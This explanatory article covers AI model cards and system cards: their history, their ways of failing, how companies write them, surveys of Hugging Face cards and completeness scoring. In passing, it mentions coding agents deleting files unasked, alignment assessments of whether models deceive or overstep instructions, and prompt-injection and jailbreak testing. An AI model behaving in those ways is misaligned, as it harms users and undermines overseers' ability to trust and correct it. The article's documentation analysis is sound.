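# Making AI model cards and system cards describe how systems actually behave

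## What model cards and system cards are for

AI developers publish model cards and system cards to describe their products. A model card describes one trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card describes a model together with the software around it and the safeguards its developer adds before people use it, such as filters, refusals and monitoring. Developers often use the two names interchangeably, and "card" alone can mean either.

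People usually read a model card or system card to predict how a system will behave in use. A hospital manager choosing transcription software wants to know how often it will mishear drug names when the hospital's doctors dictate them on a noisy ward. A programmer about to give a coding agent access to a company's files wants to know how often it deletes things without being asked. Neither can try every case beforehand, so they have to treat the developer's evaluations, meaning tests of the model under stated conditions, as evidence about untested cases. Even a long and candid card can be of little help if, for instance, the tests ran on an earlier version, or the card reports only an average when the reader cares about one group of users.

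### The original template

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), nearly all of them at Google, proposed the form that later developers most often cite. They had seen errors in commercial face recognition come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. They also noted that makers of electronic components had long supplied datasheets showing how a part performs under different test conditions. Machine learning had no equivalent, so they suggested a record of one to two pages with nine sections.

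| Section | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which results may vary |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Datasets behind the test results, and the reasons for choosing them |
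| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further testing needed, advice on use |

Mitchell and colleagues' central demand was that the quantitative analyses be disaggregated, with a separate figure for each group or condition instead of one average. An average can hide poor results for some people. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 98 percent of words right for nine speakers in ten and 70 percent right for the tenth. If everyone talks the same amount, the average is a respectable-looking 95.2 percent, even though the product garbles almost every sentence the tenth speaker says.

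"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for results on combinations of groups as well as on each group separately. Its reason comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court found no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory, so counting by sex alone or by race alone could not show that a Black woman had no chance of either job.

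The proposal includes two example cards. The first is for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its four error rates were all between 4 and 14 percent overall, but a much larger share of its "smiling" labels were wrong for older men than for any other group by age and sex. The second is for a tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better, which Mitchell and colleagues took as a reason to update the card with every release.

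At about the same time, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, and IBM proposed FactSheets. A datasheet explains why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service and is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product.

### From models to systems

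Models usually reach users as part of a larger system. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made this argument when it introduced "system cards" in February 2022, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration quotes it in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta gave the example of an image classifier that might help flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend pleasant ones in another, so a description of the classifier alone doesn't show what either product does. A system card could follow an actual input through the whole system, step by step, to the final ranking or prediction.

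OpenAI adopted the format but shifted its emphasis from explaining how a product works to explaining its risks. It published a document of this kind for the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a system card for the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's reasons, given in comments to NTIA, were that a system's effects depend on the use case, the setting, usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, none of which is a property of the model.

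Later products made the distinction between a model and a system more obvious. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower "thinking" model, joined by a router that chose which of the two would answer each request. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Even an accurate model card for the thinking model would not have shown ChatGPT users how often that model was answering them.

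Conversely, two products can share one model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with the same underlying model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A model card in the strict sense would be identical for both, because they differ only at the system level.

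### A current card

The one-to-two-page record can now run to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has its last contents entry on page 210. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published that May, has its last on page 246. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar structure, and its tenth section, on the most severe risks, starts on page 71.

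The Fable and Mythos card has an executive summary, a short introduction and seven main parts. It describes the training data in two paragraphs. The first part covers evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sets out publicly how the company tests models and what it will do at each level of risk. The next three parts cover cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, and the model's safety as an agent that takes actions on a computer. The fifth is a nearly fifty-page alignment assessment, which examines whether the model deceives people or oversteps its instructions. The sixth covers the model's possible welfare, and the last presents some forty pages of capability results.

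Demographic breakdowns were central to the 2018 template, but they no longer organise the document. The closest equivalent is a few pages on bias and on performance in different languages. Where results are still broken down, it is mostly by condition. Anthropic, for example, reports resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) separately for coding, computer use and web browsing, which is the useful breakdown for a buyer deciding where to deploy an agent.

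A system card is also only one document in a set. Anthropic publishes risk reports too, in which it argues from evidence how large the risks from all its models are, given its protections. Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.8 card that the risk report gives the overall level of risk, while the card describes one new model and how it changes that level, if at all. A reader who has only the card therefore can't tell how large the overall risk is.

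### Who reads cards, and what they need

Software developers and people affected by a model's decisions need different information, too different for one short document to serve everyone, although Mitchell and colleagues hoped it would.

Buyers choosing between products need results on tasks like their own, for the configuration on sale, in a form they can compare across developers. They also need a plain list of uses to avoid. Engineers have already chosen a model and must build around its weaknesses, so they look for error types, thresholds and settings. They also need exact version numbers to match a known bug to the model they are running.

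To check whether a result is right, researchers need the method in enough detail to repeat the test, a measure of uncertainty, and ideally data that outsiders can obtain. They are also the people most likely to read a card from end to end. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major card section by section, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect. That is a fair account of why cards grow, and it also means that the important page can be hard to find quickly.

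Regulators need to see which risks the developer examined, what it concluded and who is accountable for that conclusion, and some developers are now legally required to publish such information. The Mozilla Foundation told NTIA that cards can give regulators a starting point for investigations. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". The same card can help regulators and still fail these other readers. NTIA suggested disclosing information at several levels of detail, with something like a food label at the top.

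An auditor reads a card to decide whether to vouch for it. The auditor gathers evidence on whether the card's claims meet a standard, then gives an opinion that other people can rely on. How reliable that opinion is depends on the evidence. In an audit of form, the auditor checks the document against a template, confirming that the section on intended use is there, the metrics are defined, and a responsible manager has signed. In an audit of substance, the auditor also examines the system itself by rerunning tests, sampling records of real use, or comparing the version in service with the version in the card.

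A model card can pass an audit of its form and still be false, because such an audit doesn't test the system. Suppose the template requires a decision threshold and a reason for it. The card gives a threshold of 0.5, chosen to balance two kinds of error, so the auditor marks the requirement as met. But the product team raised the threshold to 0.8 a month ago after complaints about false alarms, and the card's error rates no longer describe the system customers use. Mitchell and colleagues recognised this limit in their original proposal, writing that the accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, intended or not, and they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing as well.

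### Four ways a card can fail

A card can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a transcription model might accept forty languages and get every third word wrong in Welsh, while its card gives error rates only for English and Spanish. A Welsh council that buys the model cannot tell from the card whether the developer never tested Welsh or tested it and left the result out. NTIA ran into this problem when it compared early cards for language models, where uneven disclosure made it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". The 2018 template partly addresses this by requiring the developer to list the factors that probably matter, list the factors it tested, and explain any difference. The card for the smile detector therefore lists skin type as a likely source of error that could not be tested with the available dataset. Surveys of published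 cards count gaps of this kind, and a checklist can catch many of them.

A checklist can't catch a false statement. In an invented example, a developer reports that its chatbot refused 98 percent of requests for help with fraud, but the script that scored the test counted every error message as a refusal, and the real figure is 81 percent. The mistake is unintentional and the entry looks like a correct one, so someone has to rerun the test or inspect the records behind it to find the error. Small errors also reach published cards. Six days after releasing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected a description of test conditions from a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to an unlimited budget.

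A card's results can also be accurate only for another version of the system or for other conditions. Suppose a company tests its customer-service assistant in March with a filter checking every reply, then in June retrains the model and removes the filter to make answers faster. The March figures, still in the card, were correct but describe a system that no longer exists. Even on the day of publication, matching results to the system in use takes care, because developers deliberately test under more than one condition. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) without the safeguards it uses in production, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are reasonable, but the results measure different things. OpenAI did not rerun the safety tests for GPT-5's "pro"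 setting, which spends extra computation on each answer. It judged the results from the ordinary thinking model to be strong proxies and said so in the card, so readers know which assumption to question.

In the summary of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", while in the section on how it ran the tests, it says Mythos has "no safeguards". The second phrase may refer only to the test set-up, but the wording doesn't make this clear, so an approved customer would have to ask which figures apply to the product.

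The last failure is drawing the wrong conclusion from an accurate result. A developer might give its model forty textbook questions on microbiology, see it answer twelve correctly, and conclude that the model could not help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The score is accurate and comes from the released version. But the questions test recall, whereas a novice would want help with practical steps. The low score may also reflect poor elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance. A knowledgeable reader can find this fault from the document alone if the developer has described the test.

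Developers sometimes caution against reading too much into their own results. When a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, the company classed the result as inconclusive, because the test used simulated people and no longer separated strong models from weak ones. OpenAI revised its Astra card six days after release to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The basis for larger judgements is harder to pin down. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of those decisions are good, and agrees that the new model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks for the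 number that would have changed the answer.

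## How cards are written inside companies

A card can fail in any of these ways without anyone lying. Its facts have to pass from the people who built and tested the model, through a writer and several editors, to a manager who approves publication. All of them have other work to do, and few of them suffer if a fact is left out.

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that reads handwriting on insurance forms. The head of data collection knows that nearly all the samples came from adults in two countries. An engineer knows that a late change to make the model faster hurt its accuracy on faint pencil. He has one afternoon to draft the card, so he copies the description of the data from the card for last year's model. A product manager shortens the draft for customers and changes "often misreads faint pencil" to "works best on clear writing". A lawyer cuts a sentence about older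 claimants that a court might read as an admission. The head of the division, who has already announced the release for Monday, reads the summary and approves it. Each of them has done something defensible, but a customer with many pencilled forms gets no warning that the model often misreads faint pencil.

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI data, models and systems, and 22 papers with evidence about how people use such documents. It found that companies seldom prioritize documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Engineers often think documentation counts for less in evaluations and promotions than work on the product. Readers gain the most from a good document, but they may work in another team or company and have no say over the writer's pay.

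Managers can also overrule what the staff know. In one ethnographic study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, staff working on data labels recognised that racial identity is complicated, but the organisation still recorded race in mutually exclusive categories because business demands largely determined how it documented its data.

Inside a company, readers can make up for a poor document by asking its author questions. Many practitioners skim the existing documentation and then arrange a meeting, and user interface designers often prefer talking to data scientists over reading what they wrote. Outside buyers usually can't ask the author, so the habits that produce a tolerable internal document can produce a bad public card.

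### What documentation could achieve, and what goes wrong

Winecoff and Bogen identify four ways documentation might improve how a company manages its AI. It could inform people who later use a model, for example by warning them that the training data doesn't match their setting. It could help teams work together, since no single group sees all of development and a shared document gives them something to discuss. It could make engineers think about harm, because the template includes questions about it. And it could improve development generally. An engineer who has to justify a choice in writing may choose more carefully, a new employee can learn why the team abandoned an approach, and an auditor has something to examine.

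These benefits are mostly unproven. Only eight of the 37 proposals included any evidence from practical use, and the reviewers found little that directly links documentation to better outcomes. The studies provide much more evidence about what goes wrong.

Under time pressure, practitioners often copy text from another system's documentation, which leaves statements that were true of the old system but may be false of the new one. They also leave questions unanswered when finding the answer would mean following up with a colleague. Engineers who misunderstand how bias arises sometimes record that it isn't relevant to their work, which is worse than leaving the answer blank.

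Details are also less reliable when people write them down late, because practitioners forget what they did during development, and reconstructing it is slow and error-prone. The reasons for decisions are especially hard to recover. A script can count the training examples a year later, but it can't determine why the team dropped a data source, so automated drafting helps least with the entries readers need to judge a decision.

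Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often care more about complying with policy than about the harms the policy is meant to prevent. Practitioners themselves cite avoiding discipline for breaking company rules as a benefit of documentation. Someone who writes for that reason will cover the risks the policy lists but may miss a new one.

The review can't show how common any of this is, because Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for relevance, without fixed inclusion criteria, and give no rates for copying or faulty memory. The review also dates from 2024, before the 200-page system cards of 2026. A developer with a team assigned to such a card may have less trouble with blank sections, but extra staff alone would not stop writers from copying or aiming to satisfy the policy.

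### What it means to have "critically considered" a risk

When a team writes that it critically considered the harms its model might cause, the statement means something only if it refers to work that somebody did. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) divides this work into three activities. Recognition is noticing that a technical task raises an ethical question. Particularisation is finding out the details, such as who would be affected, in what circumstances, and what the options are. Judgement is deciding what to do and doing it.

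A team that has only recognised a risk can write "bias is a concern", which is true of almost any model. An entry can also record a decision without the details that would justify it. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, quote a card in which the company wrote only, in the ethics section, that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. But a model can learn from a postcode much of what it would have learned from race, so removing the race column doesn't show that the model is unbiased. To show that it had considered the risk critically, the company would need to name the groups it was worried about, report whether the model treated them differently, and explain what it changed or why it changed nothing.

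### Does documentation make engineers notice problems?

Boyd tested whether reading documentation helps people recognise ethical issues. The 23 participants worked with machine learning and had an average of three and a half years' experience; eight were students. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a face-recognition system that would spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour in a chain of jewellery shops. Boyd gave them 171 photographs, chosen so that 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people. Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet describing the photographs. Everyone thought aloud while working, then answered questions that moved gradually towards ethics, ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

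Seven of the eleven people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without being prompted, compared with four of the twelve without one. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because even if the datasheet had made no difference, randomly splitting the same people would have produced a gap at least that wide more than one time in five.

By the end of the interview, all twelve people without a datasheet had also named a problem. The only participant who never named one had received a datasheet but not opened it. So the engineers already knew enough to see the problems, and the datasheet at most helped them notice sooner. Boyd suggests that some of the people without a datasheet may have noticed a problem early but kept quiet because it seemed outside the task.

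The datasheet was also unusually frank in stating that the photographs were heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. A company might be more guarded in its own document. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have raised the numbers in both groups because race and policing were on many people's minds.

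Boyd could not establish any effect on judgement, because too few participants reached a decision while they worked. Their discussions did show that a team can recognise a bias problem and still choose a bad remedy. One engineer planned to write a program to darken the skin of white people in the photographs. Another had the same idea but dropped it after realising that faces differ in more than colour. Four people suggested replacing the photographs altogether. All four had the datasheet, which may have given them the confidence to reject the data.

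Bhat and colleagues studied how people write model cards. They built DocML, a tool for computational notebooks, the files in which data scientists keep code, results and notes together. It shows the sections of the 2018 model card template beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns the user about empty sections before exporting the card. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe. Sixteen people with notebook experience took part, eight with DocML and eight without. In about 40 minutes, they had to choose between two models and complete the card for one, then build a new model and update the card. The starting card was incomplete and contradicted the notebook in three places.

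Three of the eight DocML users added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race, and nobody in the other group did. Here too the numbers are small. If the tool had no effect, all three would still fall in the same group by chance one time in five. One of the three could not open DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. Bhat and colleagues accept that a laboratory session could not properly show what reminders would do in ordinary work, because they had told everybody about model cards beforehand.

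DocML did not help people find false statements. The engineers without it corrected ten of 24 planted contradictions, and those with it corrected nine. Only one DocML user fixed more than one contradiction, and that person's tool hadn't been working. For accuracy, this is the most important result in either experiment. The engineers left more than half of the errors in place, even though they had the code and the card in front of them and knew that improving the card was part of the job.

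DocML was more useful for keeping two copies of the same information consistent. Six of the eight engineers without it ended the first task with a card that didn't match the notes in their notebook. DocML stores the card's text inside the notebook, and six of its eight users avoided the problem. Winecoff and Bogen write that people make more errors when they have to document in a separate tool. Bhat and colleagues' results support that claim for mismatched copies, but not for statements that were wrong to begin with.

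### Two theories of documents written for inspectors

Long before model cards existed, sociologists were asking why organisations produce documents that don't match their work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations need outsiders to regard them as legitimate, so they adopt the structures society expects, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, whether or not these help with the work. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore let their daily work differ from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their example, hospitals count how many patients they treat but avoid counting how many they cure.

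Instead of inspecting the work, managers assume that staff are doing their jobs properly, and outside bodies accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. Staff often work hard and settle among themselves the problems that official procedures don't cover. Decoupling is weaker where customers can easily judge the product, because they notice when it doesn't work.

If cards come about this way, we would expect their headings to become more similar across the industry while the practices behind them vary. We would also expect the people who write cards to work at some distance from the engineers, with nobody regularly comparing the card with the model. Claims buyers can check themselves, such as those about speed, would be more accurate than claims about rare or distant harms.

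Some of the evidence fits Meyer and Rowan's account. Copied text keeps the form of documentation without its substance, and engineers who skim a document before arranging a meeting are coordinating informally. One of Boyd's participants took some comfort from the mere existence of the datasheet, saying that it might mean "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". But that participant then read it closely, criticised it, and analysed the ethical problems for longer than anyone else.

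Lack of time would explain most of the same failures. The volunteers in the DocML experiment had no regulator to impress or reputation to protect, and their cards still contradicted their code. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing teams that have equal time but face different levels of outside pressure, and Winecoff and Bogen report no such study. The experiments also do not compare checkable claims with uncheckable ones.

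In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traces the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability. He argues that audits promise more assurance than they can deliver, and that they bring their own values into the organisations being audited, often with harmful results.

In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) explains how this happens from day to day. Organisations prepare for audits by creating records that an auditor can follow. Staff who repeatedly produce these records come to treat them as plain facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out, and they extend the method to new areas. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) offers this account as an answer to critics of the original thesis.

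Applied to cards, it suggests that documented facts will crowd out undocumented ones. For example, a card will include a signed test report but omit an engineer's well-founded hunch that the model behaves oddly in long conversations. It also suggests that cards will keep getting longer even while the people who write them complain about them, and that effort will move from improving the system to improving the record.

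The motives that Winecoff and Bogen found, mainly compliance, are what Power would predict. The growth of cards since 2018 also fits his theory, though it may also reflect that models now do far more and developers have more to test. But most teams in the review documented too little, and nobody seems to have been eager to extend the practice. Power could reasonably reply that few of those teams faced regular audits, but that means the studies don't properly test his theory.

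The two theories differ most over whether the document changes the work. On Meyer and Rowan's account, the card mainly protects the work from interference. Power thinks that keeping records changes what people pay attention to, and in his later article he allows that this can be for the better, because a value that appears in the records is harder to ignore. The experiments slightly favour Power's view. One of Boyd's participants joked his way through the datasheet until he reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, so the question revealed work that had not been done. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," he said, and he began to think beyond the immediate task.

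### Why developers hold back

Developers also have reasons for writing less than they know. One is liability, since an admission that a model fails for some group may help a claimant prove that the company knew about the failure. Winecoff and Bogen conjecture that staff fear legal trouble or bad publicity. The fear is rational, but silence is also risky, because a customer harmed by a fault the company knew about will be able to complain that the card left it out.

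Companies also leave details out of cards to protect trade secrets and security. A detailed account of the training data could save a competitor months of work, and one of how a safeguard fails could help an attacker. A company can keep a full record internally and publish part of it, but readers then need to be told that something is missing. A heading followed by "withheld for commercial reasons" is accurate, and it lets a buyer ask for the details under a confidentiality agreement.

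Uncertainty about later uses is harder to deal with. Engineers told several researchers in the review that they felt unqualified to guess at everything people might do with a model. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will build a homework helper or a tool for sorting emergency calls. Some practitioners also worry that a list of known concerns will make customers feel safe about everything that isn't on it. This is a good reason not to pretend to foresee every use, but it doesn't justify leaving the section empty. A developer can always list, without guessing, what it did and did not test, as the 2018 template calls for.

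### Working practices that could help

A team can record decisions as it makes them so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. Each log entry needs only the date, the choice, the alternatives, the reason and a name. Winecoff and Bogen recommend documenting during development, and there is good evidence that people forget. However, none of these studies compares cards from teams that kept a log with cards from teams that did not. The closest to a test is DocML, which helped people keep their documents consistent but did not make them better at catching errors. A team would still need somebody to check the finished card against the log and the released model.

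A company can also assign the limitations section to someone outside the product team. An engineer who writes it is listing the faults of his own work shortly before release, whereas a colleague from another department has less to lose by being blunt. That colleague will also know less, so the arrangement works only if he can see the raw test results, question the engineers and delay the card until they answer. Winecoff and Bogen describe a similar division of labour, in which some staff decide what the document must contain, others write it and others judge its quality. They think this could improve understanding between teams, but they cite no experiment comparing it with using a single author.

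Asking people directly about ethical problems takes less effort. Of the twelve participants in Boyd's study who had no datasheet, eight mentioned no ethical problem while they worked. All eight named one in the interview, three of them before they were asked directly. A manager could ask the same question before approving a card. Boyd warns that if the question is on every agenda, people may soon answer "no" automatically, and suggests asking at irregular intervals. None of these studies tested this in a workplace.

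Outsiders can also take part in the writing. Winecoff and Bogen report that when researchers worked with Wikipedia communities on documentation, and used it to discuss what different people valued, the participants made better-informed decisions about designing and using AI systems. That evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and from volunteer communities, which are freer to change their minds than a company with a launch date.

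All these practices take time, which companies have to pay for. Filling in one detailed template for describing datasets took two to three hours in early trials, not counting the time needed to gather the information. Boyd proposes making attention to ethical problems part of engineers' job descriptions and counting it towards raises and promotions. One of the participants described a minimum condition: "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." Changing what engineers are rewarded for would address the cause that Winecoff and Bogen identify most clearly in their review, but neither they nor Boyd report testing it.

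## What cards leave out, and what completeness scores measure

Researchers who study what developers write in model cards usually use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. A model's main page there serves as its card, so a program can collect thousands of them at once. Surveys of these cards consistently show that developers describe how they built a model far more often than they describe its flaws. Most researchers recorded only whether a topic appears, so the surveys are much weaker evidence of whether the descriptions are true.

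### Which sections developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43 percent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads, so most models without cards were little used. The researchers used an automated keyword search to identify the sections in each card, with terms such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

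| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the hundred most popular models, more than half the cards had no evaluation section. Developers who did report test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, a practice the 2018 template was meant to end.

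A filled section can also contain very little information. Of the 639 cards that covered environmental impact, 542 used stock wording from two tools that train models automatically and write part of the card. Those entries may still be accurate, and Liang and colleagues welcome them. Among the top hundred cards, 89 percent of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production.

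Liang and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They picked 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. They then compared how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models they had left alone. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2 percent, as they did in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but this is a weak explanation because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and the comparison covered the same period. At best the experiment shows that a fuller card attracts users. It did not test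 whether they chose better models as a result.

Later surveys used human readers and found similar gaps. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people checked 39 elements in the cards of 500 popular sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 96 percent of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations, and more than half lacked key details about training.

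*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew up 43 ethical requirements that cards ought to cover, using 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of cards and ten cards, and recorded which documents covered each requirement. All ten cards explained the quality of the model's data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protects the model against outside attack, although 16 of the guidelines and all three frameworks call for it. The cards also had little on explainability, fairness and users' control over the system. Ten cards are too few to give reliable rates, but five of them came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, so the typical card is probably worse.

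*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) reports on 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading commercial models. More than 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. Across all the cards, developers used 947 different section names and put information about how to use a model under 97 of them.

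The figures for evaluation sections, 15 percent of cards in 2022 and more than 90 percent in 2025, can't be compared directly. Liang and colleagues looked for a section in every card on the site, while Mamirov and colleagues looked for the topic anywhere in 100 cards. The method of collection can matter even more. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines machine-readable inventories that list what about 98,000 Hugging Face models are made from. The inventories included a licence for 73 percent of the models, training datasets for 39 percent, a safety risk assessment for 10 percent and an intended use for none. Other researchers easily found cards that state an intended use, so the zero probably reflects how the inventories are compiled.

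### Safety wording follows the developer

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face that January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has little control over later uses. All but two of the models had a card, and 75 percent of the cards had some safety-specific content. The researchers searched the cards for words from a list of AI risks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found terms for information security in 288 cards, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and for harmful bias in 183.

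The number of safety terms depended mostly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google had many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Popularity explained less than one percent of the variation. Grouping the cards by text similarity put several developers' cards in clusters of their own.

This result and the earlier surveys, which found fuller cards on more popular models, can both be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) also cites a study in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher for documentation than the bottom 1,000. Popular models as a group have better cards than neglected ones, but within the top 500, the number of downloads no longer predicts card quality. Chae and colleagues also counted safety terms, whereas the others judged the whole card.

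When a company uses the same safety paragraph for every model, readers can learn about the company's habits from it, but not about the model. Chae and colleagues criticize warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it, what went wrong, or what kind of attack was involved. A keyword search can't distinguish such a warning from a test result, and it would count "we did not test for cybersecurity risks" as a mention of cybersecurity.

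They found two other omissions that matter to anyone building on these models. Developers often train a model on another model's outputs but rarely disclose this in a standard way, so users can't tell where its refusal behaviour came from or which faults it may have inherited. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19 percent of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

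### How a completeness score works

A completeness score turns a survey of this kind into a number. The scorer lists the items that a card should contain, gives each a weight, judges how fully the card covers each one, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight of item × coverage of item)

Mamirov and colleagues score completeness on 36 items whose weights add up to 100. Safety evaluation gets 25 points and critical risks get 20, while hardware, software and energy use get 5 combined. For each item, a program searches the web for the developer's public documents, three language models independently label the coverage "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than three dollars.

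Suppose an item rated "Detailed" gets its full weight, one rated "Mentioned" gets half, and one rated "Absent" gets nothing. Three hypothetical developers publish cards for medical chatbots, and we look only at safety evaluation and critical risks, which cover 14 items worth 45 points in total.

| Card | What it contains | Points out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A | One vague sentence on each of the 14 items, such as "the model may sometimes produce inaccurate information" | 22.5 |
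| B | Only this: "In 500 questions about drug doses, the model invented an answer to 31 percent. Do not use it for dosing." | 4 |
| C | The same as B, but with a false figure of 2 percent and no warning | 4 |

Only Card B would stop a hospital from making a dangerous mistake, but Card A gets more than five times as many points. Giving "Mentioned" less weight would narrow the gap, but Card A would stay ahead unless a vague sentence earned less than about 9 percent of the full weight. No choice of weights would separate B from C, because the judges see only the documents. Card B's developer also gets bad publicity. The easiest course for a developer who wants a higher score is to add a sentence under every missing heading and keep the 31 percent private.

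*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) bases a different scoring method on existing practice, using 217 items of documentation collected from 240 popular AI projects. The frequency of each item determines what a team should fill in first, and the coverage observed across the projects determines how much is enough. This keeps the requirements realistic, but if few projects report their failures, a card can reach the baseline without reporting any.

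Scores can also be unfair to good cards with an unusual layout. Under the rules that Kadasi and colleagues gave their readers, a card got only partial credit for naming its training data in the introduction instead of under the "Training Data" heading. The section on use has 97 different names across cards, so a careful developer could lose many points this way.

### What scoring has achieved

The best argument for scoring comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has rated the openness of large AI developers since 2023. (Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products build on.) The latest edition listed on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. The questions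 cover how the model is made, the model itself and its use after release, which is much more than a card usually covers. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time, and the companies could then respond.

The index lets readers compare companies on the same questions and see gaps they could easily miss in any one card. Of the 13 companies, 12 published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can do well on a question if it saw the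 answer in training.

The index has also led companies to disclose more. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they guard their models against theft, some for the first time, in response to the index. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the White House better security had published nothing about such protections by the end of 2024.

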